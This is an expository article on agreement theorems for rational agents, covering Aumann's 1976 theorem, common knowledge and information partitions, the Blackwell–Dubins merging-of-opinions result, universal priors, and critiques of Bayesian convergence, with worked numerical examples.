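# Agreement theorems for agents who share a universe: when Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents converge on beliefs

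## The question and the concepts it needs

Agreement theorems are results in probability theory and economics about when rational agents must hold the same beliefs. Each theorem gives conditions on two agents' initial beliefs and on what they have since learned, under which their probabilities must be equal or converge over time. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the best-known one in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Most of the theorems concern Bayesian agents, who hold a single probability distribution and revise it by a fixed rule. Some concern agents who hold a set of distributions, including the infra-Bayesian agents that the researcher Vanessa Kosoy studies. These agents judge a plan by its worst case over the set.

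In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) imagines Alice and Bob, who begin with the same probabilities and trust each other to be honest and rational. They go off, live different lives, and meet again with different opinions about who will win an election. Must they end up with the same probabilities? It seems not, because each has evidence the other lacks, and a difference in evidence is a very good reason for a difference in opinion.

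In a smaller example of Aaronson's, a stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Alice learns the stranger's sex and Bob learns the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, Alice is certain that the stranger is a woman and Bob gives that a probability of one half, though neither has made a mistake. They could still come to agree if Alice told Bob what she saw. She could also tell him only her probability, and Bob could infer what she saw if he knew what kind of fact she had learned. Or they could both keep observing the same stranger until their starting beliefs no longer matter.

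### Worlds, priors and posteriors

A *possible world* is a complete way things might have gone. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats each world as an entire history, which suits this subject because an agent's own observations are then part of the world. An *event* is the set of worlds in which it happens. A *prior* gives each world a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and the probability of an event is the total weight of its worlds.

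Suppose a machine draws a whole number from 1 to 9 and keeps it hidden. There are nine worlds, one for each number. Alice and Bob both start from the uniform prior, which gives each world probability 1/9, so they have a *common prior*. Alice's gauge shows only whether the number is low (1 to 3), middle (4 to 6) or high (7 to 9). Bob's gauge shows only whether it is from 1 to 4, from 5 to 8, or exactly 9.

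Each gauge divides the nine worlds into groups, and its owner knows only which group contains the actual world. This division is the agent's *information partition*, and the groups are its *cells*. Alice's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}; Bob's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. In world 1, then, Alice knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

Modelling knowledge as a partition idealises the agent somewhat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains, such an agent never knows anything false, always knows what she knows, and always knows what she does not know. The last condition is demanding, because someone who has never thought of a question does not usually know that she lacks the answer.

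An agent who learns that the world lies in a cell D crosses out every world outside D and scales up the remaining weights, in the same proportions, until they add up to one again. *Bayes' rule* comes to no more than this here:

P(A | D) = P(A ∩ D) / P(D)

The numerator is the weight of the surviving worlds in which A happens, and the denominator is the weight of all surviving worlds. Their ratio is the agent's *posterior* for A. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) write an agent's opinion in this form as a function of the world, because the agent's cell may differ from world to world.

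The event in this example is that the number is 3 or 4. In world 1, one of Alice's three remaining worlds belongs to the event, so her posterior is (1/9)/(3/9) = 1/3. Two of Bob's four remaining worlds belong to it, so his posterior is (2/9)/(4/9) = 1/2. The table lists both posteriors for every world.

| Actual world | Alice's cell | Alice's posterior for "3 or 4" | Bob's cell | Bob's posterior for "3 or 4" |
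|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | {1,2,3} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 4 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {1,2,3,4} | 1/2 |
| 5 or 6 | {4,5,6} | 1/3 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 7 or 8 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {5,6,7,8} | 0 |
| 9 | {7,8,9} | 0 | {9} | 0 |

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

An agent *knows* an event in a given world if her whole cell lies inside the event. In world 1, both Alice and Bob know that the number is at most 4. Alice also knows that Bob knows this, because his gauge shows the 1-to-4 reading in worlds 1, 2 and 3 alike. Bob does not know that Alice knows it, because as far as he can tell, the number could be 4, in which case Alice would see "middle" and could not rule out a 5 or a 6.

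An event is *common knowledge* between two agents when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end. Aaronson uses an old puzzle to show why this differs from a fact that everyone merely knows. Two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both therefore know that at least one forehead is muddy. But neither knows that the other knows this, because if her own forehead were clean, the other child would see no mud. A teacher then announces, in front of both, that at least one forehead is muddy, and asks any child who knows that her own is muddy to stand up. Neither stands. Each then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other child would have stood up at once, so both stand at the second request. Both children already knew what the teacher announced, but the announcement made it common knowledge,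 and they could not have worked out that their own foreheads were muddy without that.

Geanakoplos (1992), in *Common Knowledge*, describes common knowledge as the limit of a potentially infinite chain of reasoning. Nobody can check an infinite chain step by step, but Aumann gave a finite test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Friedell had a finite method some years earlier. In Aumann's test, one takes all the cells of both agents' partitions and merges any that overlap, repeating until no overlaps remain. The result is a new partition called the *meet*, or finest common coarsening. It is a coarsening of both agents' partitions because merging cells removes distinctions, and it is the finest one because it removes no more than necessary. An event is common knowledge in a world exactly when it contains the whole cell of the meet in which that world lies.

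In the nine-world example, Alice's {1,2,3} overlaps Bob's {1,2,3,4}, which shares world 4 with Alice's {4,5,6}, which shares 5 and 6 with Bob's {5,6,7,8}, which shares 7 and 8 with Alice's {7,8,9}, which contains Bob's {9}. All the cells therefore merge, and the meet is a single cell containing all nine worlds. In world 1, the only common knowledge is what is true in every world, such as that the number is at most 9.

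In world 1 both agents know that the number is not 9, but this is not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out 4. If the number were 4, Alice could not rule out 5. If it were 5, Bob could not rule out 7, and if it were 7, Alice could not rule out 9. So the first three levels of knowledge hold in world 1, but the fourth does not. Bob does not know that Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows that the number is not 9.

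The meet is more informative if Bob's marks move. If his readings cover 1 to 4, 5 to 6, and 7 to 9, merging leaves two cells, {1,2,3,4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. It is then common knowledge in world 1 that the number is at most 6. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis use a test that gives the same answer: an event is common knowledge in all of its worlds if, in each of them, both agents' cells lie inside it. The event {1,2,3,4,5,6} passes with the new marks but fails with the old ones, because Bob's old cell at world 5 extends to 8.

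Opinions are events too, because "Bob's posterior is 1/2" is true in some worlds and false in others, and the same distinctions apply to them. In world 1 with the original marks, Alice gives "3 or 4" a probability of 1/3 and Bob gives it 1/2. Each knows the other's number, since Bob's posterior is 1/2 in all three worlds that Alice considers possible, and Alice's is 1/3 in all four that Bob considers possible. They knowingly disagree, and neither is being irrational. But Bob does not know that Alice knows his number. He considers world 4 possible, and there she would consider worlds 5 and 6 possible, where his posterior is 0. Aumann's theorem is about posteriors that are common knowledge, and in this example Alice and Bob have to talk before their posteriors become common knowledge.

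All these calculations implicitly assume that Alice and Bob know where each other's marks are and that both know the prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the assumption about the partitions to the model itself, in which the description of a world includes what each agent can tell apart there. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues that the usual reason for assuming a common prior supports only the claim that rational agents update from it, not that they know which prior it is, let alone that this is common knowledge.

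### What "agreeing" can mean

People who work on these theorems use "agreement" to mean at least three different things, and a proof about one may imply nothing about the others.

Two agents agree in Aumann's sense if they give an event the same probability once their probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if their evidence differs. A LessWrong review of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die out of the other's sight. Both give probability 1/6 to the dice matching, before the rolls and after seeing their own die, whatever it shows. This is common knowledge, so they agree. But Alice knows what her die shows, while Bob gives each face of it probability 1/6. If she told him her number, he would know whether the dice match.

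It is also not enough for the numbers to happen to coincide. In another of the review's examples, a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90 percent of the time. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one flip, chosen independently at random, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90 percent confident that the coin favours heads. One might say they agree by luck. When Abigail states her number, Benjamin learns that she also saw heads, possibly on a different flip, and his probability rises to about 94 percent.

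Agents can also converge in a different sense, in their *forecasts*. Two agents can start from different priors, observe the same data, and give ever closer probabilities to what they will observe next. This is the *merging of opinions*, the subject of a 1962 theorem. It doesn't require either agent to know that the other exists.

Agents can also agree about *hidden facts*, meaning whatever lies behind the observations. A third person, Carol, reads the same gauge as Alice. Carol also gives low, middle and high a probability of 1/3 each, but within the low range her prior puts 1/4 on world 1 and 1/24 on each of worlds 2 and 3. Before the reading, she and Alice make identical forecasts of the gauge. After it comes up "low", both correctly expect it to go on showing "low". But Carol now gives a probability of (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4 to the number being 1, while Alice gives it 1/3, and further readings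 will not change either probability. This disagreement matters to someone betting on the number, but not to someone who only wants to predict the gauge.

### What a shared universe adds

In all of these senses, the agents need one thing to agree about. In the model it is the single actual world, which lies in both one of Alice's cells and one of Bob's. Their evidence can therefore differ but not conflict. For example, there is no world in which Alice's gauge reads "high" and Bob's reads "1 to 4". Because one history produces both readings, each reading is evidence about the other. If Alice sees "low", she knows what Bob's gauge shows. If she sees "middle", she gives probability 1/3 to his 1-to-4 reading and 2/3 to his 5-to-8 reading.

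Now suppose Alice and Bob each have a machine in a separate room, and each machine draws its own number independently. They have the same gauges as before and the same uniform prior for each machine. Alice's reading is no evidence about Bob's number. If she concludes that her number is low and he concludes that his is high, they aren't disagreeing, because their conclusions are about different numbers. The two rooms may follow exactly the same laws, but that gives Alice and Bob no reason to converge.

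Agents who share a history can still mean different things by "what I will see next". *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* avoids this problem by assuming that every world-history contains the same number of observers, all with perfect memory and each with a unique serial number. The serial numbers make "what observer 2 sees" the same event for everybody. The essay makes these assumptions to avoid anthropic reasoning, which starts from the fact that one is a particular observer among the many there might be. Without serial numbers, an agent could know the entire history of the universe and still be unsure which observer in it she is.

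## Different priors and shared observations, from 1962

In the nine-world example, Alice and Bob started from the same prior. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics, did not think rationality requires a shared prior. He accepted any prior whose probabilities are coherent. Critics worried that two scientists could then study the same data and each keep their original opinion. According to Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Savage answered in 1954 that a Bayesian who gives the truth a positive probability will eventually learn it if the observations are informative. Two such people who watch the same data should therefore end up agreeing. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, quotes a 1963 paper in which Savage and two colleagues call this merging one reason people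 regard empirical research as objective.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Alice and Bob watch the same endless stream of observations x1, x2, x3 and so on. Each has a prior over whole streams, Q for Alice and P for Bob, and each updates on everything they have seen so far. The theorem is about the *total variation distance* between their forecasts, which is the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event (strictly, the least upper bound of the gaps):

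d_n = max over events A of | Q(A | x1…xn) − P(A | x1…xn) |

The event can be as simple as heads on the next toss, or it can concern the entire future, such as heads making up exactly half of all tosses in the long run. If the distance is 0.01, the two agents differ by at most one percentage point on any event in the stream. They may still differ about a hidden fact behind the stream, as Acemoglu and colleagues stress.

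The theorem requires *absolute continuity*. Alice's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Bob's if she gives probability zero to every event that he does. In that case, d_n goes to 0 with probability one under Alice's prior. If Bob's prior is also absolutely continuous with respect to Alice's, d_n goes to 0 with probability one under his prior too.

An example from Zaffora Blando shows why the direction of absolute continuity matters. Alice is sure that a coin is fair. Bob gives probability 1/4 to the coin being fair and 3/4 to it having a 1/3 chance of landing heads. Bob gives every event at least a quarter of the probability Alice gives it, so her prior is absolutely continuous with respect to his. She is certain that his forecasts will converge to hers. But Bob gives probability 3/4 to the coin landing heads a third of the time in the long run, which Alice considers impossible.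 He therefore gives probability 3/4 to their never agreeing.

The proof, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* sets out in full, follows one number, the ratio of the probabilities that the two priors gave to the data so far:

Z_n = Q(x1…xn) / P(x1…xn)

Suppose Alice gives heads on the next toss probability q and Bob gives it p. Heads multiplies Z by q/p, and tails multiplies it by (1−q)/(1−p). By Bob's probabilities the expected multiplier is p·(q/p) + (1−p)·(1−q)/(1−p) = 1, so the expected value of Z after the toss is its current value. This makes Z a *martingale*, and since Z is never negative, Bob gives probability one to its converging to a limit, Z∞. Because of absolute continuity, Alice's probability for any event is Bob's probability with each stream weighted by Z∞, so she gives probability zero to Z∞ being zero.

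After n observations, then, Alice's forecasts are Bob's forecasts with each possible future reweighted by Z∞/Z_n. The distance between them is half the average size of the correction:

d_n = E_P[ |Z∞ − Z_n| given x1…xn ] / (2 Z_n)

As Z_n settles, the numerator goes to zero while the denominator approaches a positive number, so the distance goes to zero.

The distance between Alice's and Bob's beliefs need not shrink at every step. QuantEcon gives an example with five worlds. Bob assigns each a probability of 1/5, while Alice assigns them 0, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 2/5, so the distance is 0.2. The first observation shows whether the world is among the first two or the last three. In the first case, Alice becomes certain of world 2 while Bob is split evenly between worlds 1 and 2, so the distance rises to 1/2. In the second case, it falls to 1/6. Alice expects a distance of 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/6,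 or about 0.233, so she expects the first observation to move their beliefs slightly further apart before later evidence brings them together.

### Two priors for one coin

Suppose Alice and Bob watch tosses of a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. Alice's prior over that probability is Beta(1,1), which spreads its weight evenly from 0 to 1. Bob's is Beta(9,1), which puts most of its weight near 1. An agent with a Beta(a,b) prior who has seen k heads in n tosses forecasts heads with probability (a + k)/(a + b + n), as though she had already seen a heads and b tails before the first toss. Before any tosses, Alice forecasts heads at 1/2 and Bob at 9/10. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, Alice's forecast is 51/102, or 0.50, and Bob's is 59/110, or about 0.536.

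| Tosses | Heads | Alice's forecast of heads | Bob's forecast of heads | Total variation distance, whole future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.536 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.03 |

The last column falls much more slowly than the gap between the forecasts. After 100 tosses, Alice and Bob differ most on whether the long-run share of heads will be below about 0.516. Alice gives this a probability of about 63 percent and Bob about 33 percent. The ratio Z is then about 22, meaning that the actual sequence was about 22 times as probable under Alice's prior as under Bob's. If half the tosses continue to be heads, Z will settle near 28.

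How long merging takes depends on the priors and the coin. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins for a sceptic with prior Beta(1,8) and an optimist with prior Beta(8,1), drawing each coin's bias from the sceptic's prior. The average distance was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4 percent of the time, because the optimist had given such biases almost no weight.

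The theorem does not cover a coin that really is fair. Both Beta priors are continuous over the biases, so they give probability zero to the long-run share of heads being exactly 1/2, which is certain to happen with a fair coin. Someone who knew that the coin was fair would therefore remain at distance 1 from both Alice and Bob forever, even though their forecasts of the next toss approach hers. Alice and Bob still merge with each other. QuantEcon derives this from another result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, by which both posteriors approach the same bell curve.

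### When the priors are too far apart

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe absolute continuity as agreement on which events are possible. These events include ones that only an infinite stream of observations can settle, so the condition is stronger than it sounds.

Suppose Alice is certain that the coin's bias is 0.30 and Bob is certain that it is 0.75. Both give every finite sequence of heads and tails a positive probability, but no sequence of tosses will change either's belief about the bias. Their forecasts of the next toss will always differ by 0.45. The total variation distance between their beliefs also stays at 1, because Alice is sure that the long-run share of heads will be 0.30 and Bob is sure that it will be 0.75. Zaffora Blando calls this permanent, maximal disagreement *polarization*.

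Priors can also fail to merge when the disagreement about each successive observation shrinks toward zero. In another of QuantEcon's examples, Bob expects each reading of an instrument to scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If Alice expects the m-th reading to scatter around 2/m instead, their priors merge. If she expects it to scatter around 2/√m, they never do, although their expectations for each reading still grow closer. The priors merge only if the squares of her shifts from 0 have a finite sum. In the second case the sum is infinite, so the small disagreements together are enough to tell the two priors apart with certainty.

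The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1994, as Zaffora Blando reports, that absolute continuity is also necessary, so Bob's forecasts merge with Alice's in this sense only if her prior is absolutely continuous with respect to his. They also studied *weak merging*, which requires only that forecasts of the next observation converge.

### A bound on the total error

The theorem sets no deadline, but a stronger assumption gives a numerical guarantee for forecasts of the next observation. Suppose Bob's prior ξ has a *grain of truth*, which means that it gives a positive weight w to the process μ that actually generates the data. By Bayes' rule, his posterior for μ after n observations is

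w · μ(x1…xn) / ξ(x1…xn)

A posterior cannot exceed 1, so μ(x1…xn)/ξ(x1…xn) is at most 1/w, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/w).

The probability of a sequence is the product of the forecasts made at each step. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum with one term per step. The average of each term, taken over what the true process may produce next, is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of Bob's forecast from the true one:

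KL_t = Σ μ(x | past) · ln[ μ(x | past) / ξ(x | past) ], summed over the possible next observations x

The divergence is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. Adding up the steps gives

E_μ[ KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_n ] ≤ ln(1/w), for every n

The right-hand side does not grow with n, so Bob's total expected error over all time is bounded and his errors must tend to zero.

In the earlier example, Bob gave a fair coin probability 1/4. If the coin is fair, his total expected error is at most ln 4, or about 1.39 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. His first forecast gives heads probability 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.375, an error of about 0.032 nats. The expected number of tosses on which his error is at least that large is therefore below 43.

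The Beta priors get no such guarantee. They give no single bias a positive weight, so w is zero and the bound is infinite.

### Universal priors on different machines

An agent can make sure of a grain of truth, without knowing what the truth might be, by using Ray Solomonoff's *universal prior*, from the 1960s, which includes every process that a computer program can describe. A process whose shortest program is L bits long gets a weight w of roughly 2^−L. If the environment's shortest program is 100 bits long, ln(1/w) is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats, in total over all time.

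By Pinsker's inequality, the squared gap between two forecasts is at most half the divergence between them. If each observation is 0 or 1, the expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more than 0.1 is therefore below 3,500. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) use the same inequality in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*.

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so there are many universal priors. Suppose Alice and Bob use different machines, and the shortest program for the environment is 100 bits long on both. Each agent's total expected error is then at most about 69 nats. Both agents' forecasts approach the true ones, so they also approach each other. They can differ by more than 0.2 only when at least one of them is more than 0.1 from the truth, which happens fewer than 7,000 times in expectation.

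The environment may well take more bits on one machine than on the other. But each universal machine can run the other's programs through a translator, so the difference is at most the translator's length. If the translator is 50 bits long, an environment that takes 100 bits on Alice's machine takes at most 150 on Bob's, which makes his budget at most about 104 nats. Translators can be arbitrarily long, however, so the guarantee is weak if someone chooses a machine that needs a very long one.

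The budget also does not determine when the errors occur. For example, suppose Alice and Bob consider only two hypotheses, "always 1" and "1 for the first million steps, then 0 forever". Alice's machine makes the first hypothesis about a billion times as probable as the second, and Bob's does the reverse. They agree almost perfectly for a million steps. Then Alice is nearly certain that the next symbol is 1, Bob is nearly certain that it is 0, and whoever is wrong loses about 21 nats on that step. They agree again afterward, but that would be little help if the step where they disagreed was the one that mattered.

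The usual universal prior is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print a few symbols and then stop, or run for ever without printing another, so the probabilities of a next 0 and a next 1 can add up to less than one. Zaffora Blando defines such an object as a *semimeasure*. The error bound still holds, because the same derivation works if we count the missing probability as a third outcome, "no further symbol", which has probability zero in a true environment that never stops.

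A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the universal prior exactly. De Heide (2021) points out in *Bayesian learning*, citing the philosopher Hilary Putnam among others, that a Bayesian cannot include every possible truth in a prior, even in theory. This is easy to show for a forecaster that is itself a program, because one can write another program that always outputs the symbol to which the forecaster assigns the lower probability. The forecaster will then never give the actual next symbol a probability above one half, however many symbols it has observed.

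An agent could start with a few hypotheses and add others as people think of them. De Heide examines a proposal of this kind by the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, and finds that it loses the guarantee of convergence even after the true hypothesis has been added. An endless supply of new hypotheses, each made to fit the data already seen, can keep drawing probability away from the true one. To prevent this, De Heide limits the initial weight of each new hypothesis and treats it as having predicted the old data exactly as well as the agent did, so that it gains no advantage from fitting them.

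### Belot's objection

In both the Blackwell–Dubins theorem and Savage's claim, success comes "with probability one", and that probability may be the agent's own. Alice is certain that her beliefs and Bob's will merge, but her certainty comes from the same prior that is in doubt. The philosopher Gordon Belot objected to this in 2013. As Zaffora Blando (2024) reports in *Pride and Probability*, he argued that a Bayesian must give probability zero to being misled for ever, even if she knows that many possible streams would mislead her. He considers this irrational overconfidence.

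His argument uses hypotheses that no finite amount of data can settle, such as "from some point on, the stream is all zeros". An agent is open-minded about this hypothesis if, whatever she has seen so far, some further data would bring her probability for it to at least 1/2 and some other data would bring it below 1/2. Some streams therefore move her probability back and forth across 1/2 forever, so she never converges to the truth. These streams are *topologically typical*, roughly because any finite beginning can be extended to produce another crossing. Yet she must assign probability zero to the whole set of them.

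Topological typicality is a peculiar standard for judging how bad this failure is. In one of Zaffora Blando's examples, the streams in which heads make up half of all tosses in the long run are topologically *atypical*, although a fair coin produces one of them with probability one. So it is hard to see why someone tossing coins should worry about a failure merely because it is typical in this sense. Belot's more basic point, that the guarantee is internal to the prior, does not depend on topology.

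Brian Skyrms had already accepted that point in 1984 and denied that it was a defect. If Alice asks why she should believe that the actual stream is not one of the exceptions, the answer is that she already does, since the probability is her own degree of belief. On this view, the theorem shows that a coherent agent cannot be sceptical about learning from experience, and it was never meant to persuade anyone who rejects that agent's prior.

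Others would change the Bayesian framework. Zaffora Blando lists Simon Huttegger's proposal to ignore distinctions between events that would take infinitely many observations to draw, and Brian Weatherson's proposal to represent an agent by a set of probability functions. Adam Elga, and later Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, suggest dropping *countable additivity*, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. An agent without this rule can give some probability to never converging to the truth. Dropping the rule has a serious drawback, because the martingale proof uses it.

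Zaffora Blando keeps the framework and asks when the problem arises. For several classes of questions that are close enough to decidable from finite data, the streams on which a Bayesian succeeds are topologically typical as well. Every sufficiently complex class contains some questions for which they are not.

Another line of work replaces "with probability one" with a description of the streams on which the agent succeeds. It uses *algorithmic randomness*, which defines when a single stream looks typical of a given prior. A test is a computable procedure that lists a sequence of sets of streams, the n-th with probability at most 2^−n under the prior. A stream fails the test if it belongs to every set, and it is *Martin-Löf random* for the prior if it passes every such test. In her earlier paper, Zaffora Blando shows that if every stream random for Alice's computable prior is also random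 for Bob's, then his forecasts merge with hers.

Huttegger and colleagues connect randomness directly with the error budget. They consider every computable prior that rules out no finite sequence and whose total expected divergence from Alice's forecasts is finite, as it is for any prior that gives hers a positive weight. They prove that a stream is Martin-Löf random for Alice's prior exactly when each of these priors has a finite total divergence from hers along that stream. This is much more informative than saying that the exceptions have probability zero. But "random" here means random by Alice's prior, so the result gives no independent assurance to somebody who distrusts that prior.

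Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, does not assume that either forecaster's probabilities are correct. He proves that if two people keep issuing forecasts for the whole future, either their forecasts converge in total variation or at least one of the forecasters is discredited. A forecaster is discredited if someone grows rich without limit by betting at the forecaster's odds, without ever risking debt.

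The two agents who were certain of their coins show how this works. If Alice offers odds based on 0.30, a gambler can stake his money according to Bob's 0.75. Each head multiplies his capital by 0.75/0.30 = 2.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. After 75 heads in 100 tosses, he has more than a billion billion times his starting capital. This multiple is the ratio of the probabilities that Bob and Alice gave to the data, which the proof of the 1962 theorem also relies on. Anyone with the record of forecasts and tosses can calculate it.

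## A common prior and private information, from 1976

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies only if Alice and Bob watch the same data. Aumann's theorem applies even if they have seen entirely different data, but it requires that they start from the same prior and that their posteriors for some event be common knowledge. Aumann proved that the two posteriors are then equal. He published the result "with some diffidence" because he considered it mathematically trivial once one has the right definitions.

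### The proof

Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for an event A is q and Bob's is r. Let M be the cell of the meet that contains the actual world. Anything that is common knowledge holds in every world of M, so Alice's posterior is q and Bob's is r throughout M.

The meet comes from merging cells, so M consists of whole cells of Alice's partition. Call them C1, C2, …, Ck. Her posterior in each of them is q, which means that

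P(A ∩ Ci) = q · P(Ci)

Her cells do not overlap, so we can add these equations up:

P(A ∩ M) = q · P(M)

Therefore q = P(A | M), the probability someone would assign to A after learning only that the world is in M. Since M also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, the same sum over his cells gives r = P(A | M). Alice and Bob have the same prior, so P(A | M) is the same for both, and q = r.

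The nine-world example shows the contradiction that would otherwise arise. With Bob's marks moved to 1–4, 5–6 and 7–9, one cell of the meet is {1,2,3,4,5,6}. Suppose Bob's posterior for some event is 1/2 in both of his cells there. The event then contains two of the worlds 1 to 4 and one of the worlds 5 and 6, or three of the six worlds in total. If Alice's posterior for the same event were 1/3 in both of her cells, the event would contain one of the worlds 1 to 3 and one of the worlds 4 to 6, or only two of the six, which contradicts the count from Bob's posteriors.

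The two posteriors can differ if only one of them is common knowledge. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely worlds. Alice's cells are {1,2} and {3,4}, Bob's are {1,2,3} and {4}, and the event is {1,4}. Alice's posterior is 1/2 in every world, so it is common knowledge. In world 1 Bob's posterior is 1/3, and Alice knows this. But it is not common knowledge, because Bob cannot rule out world 3, where Alice would consider world 4 possible and so would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

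### How talking produces agreement

Alice and Bob can make their posteriors common knowledge by taking turns stating them. Each statement is public, so both can rule out every world in which the speaker would have stated a different posterior, and each knows that the other has done so. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if the number of worlds is finite, the posteriors stop changing after finitely many statements and are then equal.

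In the nine-world example with the original marks, the event is "3 or 4" and the actual world is 1.

| Statement | Worlds it rules out | Reason | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | She would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | He would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4 | She would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | none | | 1 to 3 |

Bob learns nothing new about the number from Alice's first statement, since he already knew it was at most 4, and Alice learns nothing new about it from his reply. But the two statements make it common knowledge that the number is at most 4, which changes what Bob can infer when Alice says "1/3" again. If the number were 4, Alice's gauge would have read "middle" and she would still have begun with 1/3, but after Bob's reply she would have known the number was 4 and said 1. When she repeats 1/3, Bob can rule out 4 and change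 his mind.

Counting cells shows why this process must end. A statement by Alice rules out whole cells of hers, or what is left of them, but never the cell she is in. If she starts with K cells and Bob starts with L, at most K − 1 of her statements and L − 1 of his can rule anything out. The total is at most K + L − 2, which is four in this example, where three statements did so. Once Alice and Bob have each made a statement that rules out nothing, one after the other, neither will ever say anything different. Each posterior is then the same in every remaining world, as the proof requires.

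The number of cells and the number of rounds can both be very large. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any n there is a dialogue in which one agent repeats one number and the other repeats a different one for n exchanges, after which the second agent adopts the first's number. Aaronson later studied how many messages agents need to reach approximate agreement.

The agents do not reach agreement by averaging their posteriors. Pacuit (2011), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example with two scientists and seven worlds. Worlds 1 to 7 have prior weights of 2, 4, 8, 4, 5, 7 and 2 out of 32, and the scientists assess the probability of the event {2,3,5,6}. The first scientist's experiment shows which of the cells {1,2,3}, {4} and {5,6,7} contains the actual world, and the second's shows whether it is in {1,2,5} or {3,4,6,7}. In world 7, the first scientist's posterior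 is 12/14, or about 0.86, and the second's is 15/21, or about 0.71.

They exchange these numbers at the same time, which lets the first scientist rule out world 5 and the second rule out world 4. Their posteriors become 7/9 (about 0.78) and 15/17 (about 0.88), so the second scientist, who was the less confident of the two, is now the more confident. After another exchange, the second scientist can also rule out world 3, and both settle on 7/9. World 7 is not in the event, so they have agreed on a probability of 78 percent for something false, and the second scientist was closer to the truth before the conversation.

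Two people can even state the same number several times and then both change it. The table below rescales a construction by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis to whole numbers. Alice knows the row and Bob the column. The entries are prior weights out of 80 for worlds in which the event is true or false.

| | Column X | Column Y | Column Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | true 9, false 3 | – | false 24 |
| Row 2 | – | true 3 | false 9 |
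| Row 3 | false 24 | true 8 | – |

Suppose the actual world is in row 1 and column X. Alice says 1/4, which rules out nothing because she would say 1/4 in any row. Bob also says 1/4. This rules out columns Y and Z, where he would have been certain. Alice now considers only the top left entry and says 3/4. Bob then rules out row 3, where she would have said 0, and he says 3/4 too.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 2023 that almost any finite sequence of numbers could begin such a dialogue. The only exception is a sequence in which one person says 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately repeat it. So we usually cannot conclude from a transcript of changing opinions, however strange, that the speakers are irrational.

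To learn from someone's probability, a listener has to know what kinds of evidence could have produced it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose bias has a uniform prior. If Alice and Bob each see one toss, heads for her and tails for him, their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. Suppose instead that each saw four tosses, with three heads for Alice and one for Bob, but neither knows how many the other saw. Their probabilities are still 2/3 and 1/3, but Alice's 2/3 could come from one toss, four tosses or more, so Bob can't tell how much weight to give it. The theorem still guarantees that they will agree if they keep exchanging numbers, but only because it assumes a common prior over how many tosses each of them would see.

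### Agreement without all the evidence

In the nine-world dialogue, Alice and Bob end up with the probability they would have reached by showing each other their gauges. This doesn't always happen, as the example of the two dice showed. In a simpler example, Alice sees one of two fair coins and Bob sees the other. Whatever they see, each gives a probability of 1/2 to the coins matching, although they could find out whether the coins match by sharing what they saw.

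The same thing can happen when the odds are uneven. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, describe two firms, each of which knows only whether its own result was a profit or a loss. Suppose the prior gives probability 0.4 to both making a profit, 0.4 to both making a loss, and 0.1 to each of the two mixed outcomes. Then each firm gives probability 0.8 to their results being the same, whatever its own result is.

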